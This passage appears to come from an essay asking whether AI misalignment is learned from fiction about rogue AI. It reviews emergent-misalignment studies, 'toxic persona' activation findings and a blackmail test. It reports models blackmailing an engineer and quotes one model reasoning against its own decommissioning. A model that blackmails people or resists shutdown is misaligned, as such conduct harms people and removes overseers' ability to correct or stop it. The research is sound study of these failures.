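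Some critics have told the AI Futures Project, which published the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, that it shouldn't write about such things in case AIs learn from them. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the project acknowledges that a model might treat destroying humanity as the natural way to continue a story about superintelligence, but says it isn't very concerned, partly because anything its authors write is "a drop in the ocean". This is reasonable for one essay, since even the small batch of text that Tice and colleagues added at the end was as long as about 3,000 novels. The argument doesn't apply to all the writing about dangerous AI taken together, which makes up a much larger share of the training data.

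### Misbehavior without robot stories

Models can also become misaligned after training on text that has nothing to do with robots. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became overall. In the mathematics experiment, misaligned answers rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent as the training answers became more wrong. When the researchers put a false fact into a coherent story, the model believed it more and became less misaligned than when they told it to assert the fact.

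These results did not require adding a rebellious machine to the training data, but the models had already been pretrained, so the false answers could have brought out a character they had already learned. OpenAI researchers found something similar in models that gave malicious answers to many kinds of questions after training on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) identified patterns of internal activity that they called "misaligned personas". The activity of the most important one, a "toxic persona", could predict whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

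A toxic character can be human, and human villains are much more common in print than robot ones. Blackmail over an affair is a familiar plot in stories about people, and the test sets it up by giving the model a reason to threaten the engineer and the information to do it with. A model could follow that plot to its usual conclusion without having read any science fiction.

Better results on one test don't show where the behavior came from or whether it is gone. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in the original test, but Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on very similar scenarios. In later simulations of other situations, Anthropic still found model behavior that concerned it.

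A machine might also resist being switched off without imitating anyone, because it can usually do more to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running. One model that chose blackmail, quoted by Kutasov and colleagues, reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability" to serve its assigned goal. The model could have worked this out for itself, but it could equally have picked up the reasoning from a film, since HAL also says that the mission is too important for the crew to endanger.
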